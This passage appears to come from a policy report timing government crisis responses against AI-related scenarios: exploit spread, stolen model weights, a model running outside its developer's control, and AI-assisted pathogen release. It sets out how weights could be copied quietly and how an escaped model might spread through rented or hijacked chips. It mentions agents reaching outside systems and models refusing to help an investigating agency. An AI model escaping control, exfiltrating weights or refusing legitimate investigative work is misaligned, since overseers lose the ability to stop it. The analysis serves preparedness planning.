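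$$H(T) = 1{,}000 \times 2^{T/6}$$

servers. They would reach all 30 million after about 14.9 doublings, or 89 hours. The table compares this with a slower attack and with the timing of real responses.

| Action takes effect after | Real response with similar timing | Servers lost, doubling every 6 hours | Servers lost, doubling every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Choosing a lead for WannaCry | About 3,200 | About 1,300 |
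| 24 hours | COBR's meeting on WannaCry | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 days | CISA's binding order on PHP | All 30 million | 32,000 |
| 8 days | That order's deadline | All 30 million | 256,000 |

The numbers are illustrative. PHP2Shell itself never spread like this, and real growth would slow as the attackers ran out of vulnerable servers. Even so, CISA's timetable for PHP would be tolerable against the slower attack, with less than 1% of servers lost, but useless against the faster one.

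Measures that don't require every owner to install something would still work in the first day. Hosting companies and network operators could block the attack for many customers at once, and agencies could take their own exposed services offline. Governments could also make installation mandatory when a critical fix comes out, without waiting for confirmed attacks. The most valuable step is to prepare before the flaw is announced. Britain's cyber agency worked with security companies ahead of the PHP announcement, which allowed preparation that no later response could have matched.

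### Stolen weights, or a model running outside its developer's control

The theft of a model's weights can leave officials very little time to meet. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A connection carrying one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours, and one ten times as fast could copy it in 13 minutes. A thief might instead spread the transfer over 30 days, which would need only about three megabits per second, less than many people use to stream a film.

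The developer would probably be the first to know about the theft, if anyone did. A foreign intelligence service is an obvious suspect, and the 122-day median for espionage is far longer than the copying would take. Detection is therefore the stage that matters, and only the developer's own systems could detect the theft quickly enough to stop it. An automatic limit on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights would help more than any committee. It would work like the exchange's five-second pause, with an equally exact trigger, since data volume is as easy to measure as price.

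After the thief has the copy, a government can only limit its use. It could try to stop the thief from renting computing power, and it could warn the organisations most likely to be attacked. If the model was good at hacking, the government could also press them to fix the flaws the model was known to find. These steps would take days to months and would work much better against a criminal gang than against a state with its own data centres.

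There is no public record of a frontier model running itself on computers outside its developer's control. OpenAI's agents reached many outside systems in 2026, but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the tests. It could not have stopped them that way if the weights had been running elsewhere.

The company hosting the model might notice first, perhaps because of an unpaid bill or strange traffic. How fast the model spread would depend on how many suitable chips it could rent or break into, so any estimate of its doubling time is a guess. Frontier models need expensive hardware, so copies could not spread to home computers as WannaCry did, at least at first. Finding and switching off every copy would take the longest, especially if some ran abroad. Officials would have their best chance in the first hours, when there were few copies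 and a handful of cloud companies could suspend the accounts involved. They would need working phone numbers for those companies, and the companies would need a way to verify the caller.

### AI-assisted release of a pathogen

If a person used an AI model to help make and release a dangerous virus, a doctor or a public health laboratory would probably be the first to notice the outbreak. The developer might have had a chance to notice the danger earlier, when the user asked for help. Reporting the user to the police at that point could prevent the release, so this is the only scenario in which notification could make an emergency response unnecessary. How much AI adds to the danger is uncertain, and RAND's participants disagreed about it.

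AI would not change how a virus spreads between people after its release. Infections with a virus like the one that caused Covid-19 would still double every few days. But an attacker could release it in several places at once. Ten simultaneous outbreaks would put the virus 3.3 doublings ahead of a single outbreak. At three days per doubling, responders would lose about ten days before anyone fell ill.

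Detection would take longest if the release was secret, and it was also the weakest stage for dangerous diseases in Thailand. After detection, recognition is likely to be the weak point, as it was in Britain.

Existing crisis coordination could help more in this scenario than in the other three. A day spent assembling ministers would let an outbreak with a three-day doubling time grow by about 26%, which would do harm but leave time to act. Isolation, travel checks, masks and advice to avoid contact would all still work, even if nobody knew that AI was involved. Knowing about the AI's role would help investigators prevent a second attack, because the developer could search its records for other users who had asked for similar help. Police and health officials would therefore have to work in parallel.

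### Studying failures more than successes

A comparison that relies on official inquiries probably makes governments look slower than they usually are, because governments commission inquiries after disasters and rarely after crises that officials prevented. The table includes some successes, but they are mostly famous ones.

Thailand's outbreak data offer a partial check, because officials timed every event whether or not anything went wrong. They met all three targets, for detection, notification and response, in only half of events, counting all types and not only dangerous diseases. So delays are common in ordinary responses too, though most presumably did little damage.

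The AI cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because the table cannot include incidents that nobody has discovered, and those have the longest detection times. If other developers have not searched their old test runs as OpenAI did, the known cases make detection look faster than it is.

### The cost of acting too soon

A more serious objection is that speed can do harm, and the usual example is the American vaccination programme against swine flu in 1976. In February a soldier at the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey died from a flu strain related to pig viruses. Tests suggested about 230 others at the base had caught it. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and on 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

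Vaccination began on 1 October, more than six months later, after a dispute over who would pay if the vaccine injured people. By then the virus had not spread beyond the base, and no pandemic followed. Health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people before officials suspended the programme on 16 December because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

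Ford's government was right to prepare quickly, since it could not know in March what the virus would do. Its mistake was to decide to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the US health secretary in 1978, criticised officials for not separating the two decisions. Manufacturers needed months to produce the doses, so the government could have ordered them in March, watched for further cases over the summer, and decided in the autumn whether to start injecting people. If the virus had returned, waiting would have delayed vaccination very little.

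The same distinction applies to AI. Preserving logs, telling another agency and preparing a shutdown order are like making the vaccine, and officials can do them on weak evidence. Withdrawing a widely used model or closing a data centre is more like injecting it, and somebody should recheck the evidence first. The June order against Anthropic was issued without that second check.

The precautions against PHP2Shell fall between the two. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Most of these shutdowns proved unnecessary but were reversible within a day or so. They may do longer-term harm if they make administrators less willing to act on the next warning. The swine flu programme similarly reduced some Americans' trust in vaccines, although the size and duration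 of that effect are hard to measure.

### Could AI make governments faster too?

AI tools should shorten some of these stages. A model can read activity logs around the clock, which would help most with detection, and it can write and test a repair. It can also speed up the analysis of an attack, as Hugging Face found in July. A model sorting Services Australia's inbox could have flagged OpenAI's email within minutes, saving almost 36 hours.

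Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes its Gemini models as a defence against autonomous attacks. Google is selling that defence, so independent tests would be better evidence than its announcement. Attackers have the same tools and, unlike defenders, don't need a hospital's permission to use them. AI has also given defenders more work. Disclosures of new software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig, so an agency whose tools doubled its output would only roughly have kept up.

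The stages that depend on consent or authority would change much less. A model could have drafted the 2008 rescue bill in seconds, but the US House of Representatives would still have rejected it. In Australia, a better summary of the technical facts would not have reached the prime minister's office sooner unless somebody had thought to send it.

Governments also need to arrange access to these tools beforehand, or commercial models could refuse to help an agency investigating an escaped agent, as they refused to help Hugging Face. Relying on a single developer would also be risky, because the agency's best analytical tool might be the model it was investigating.
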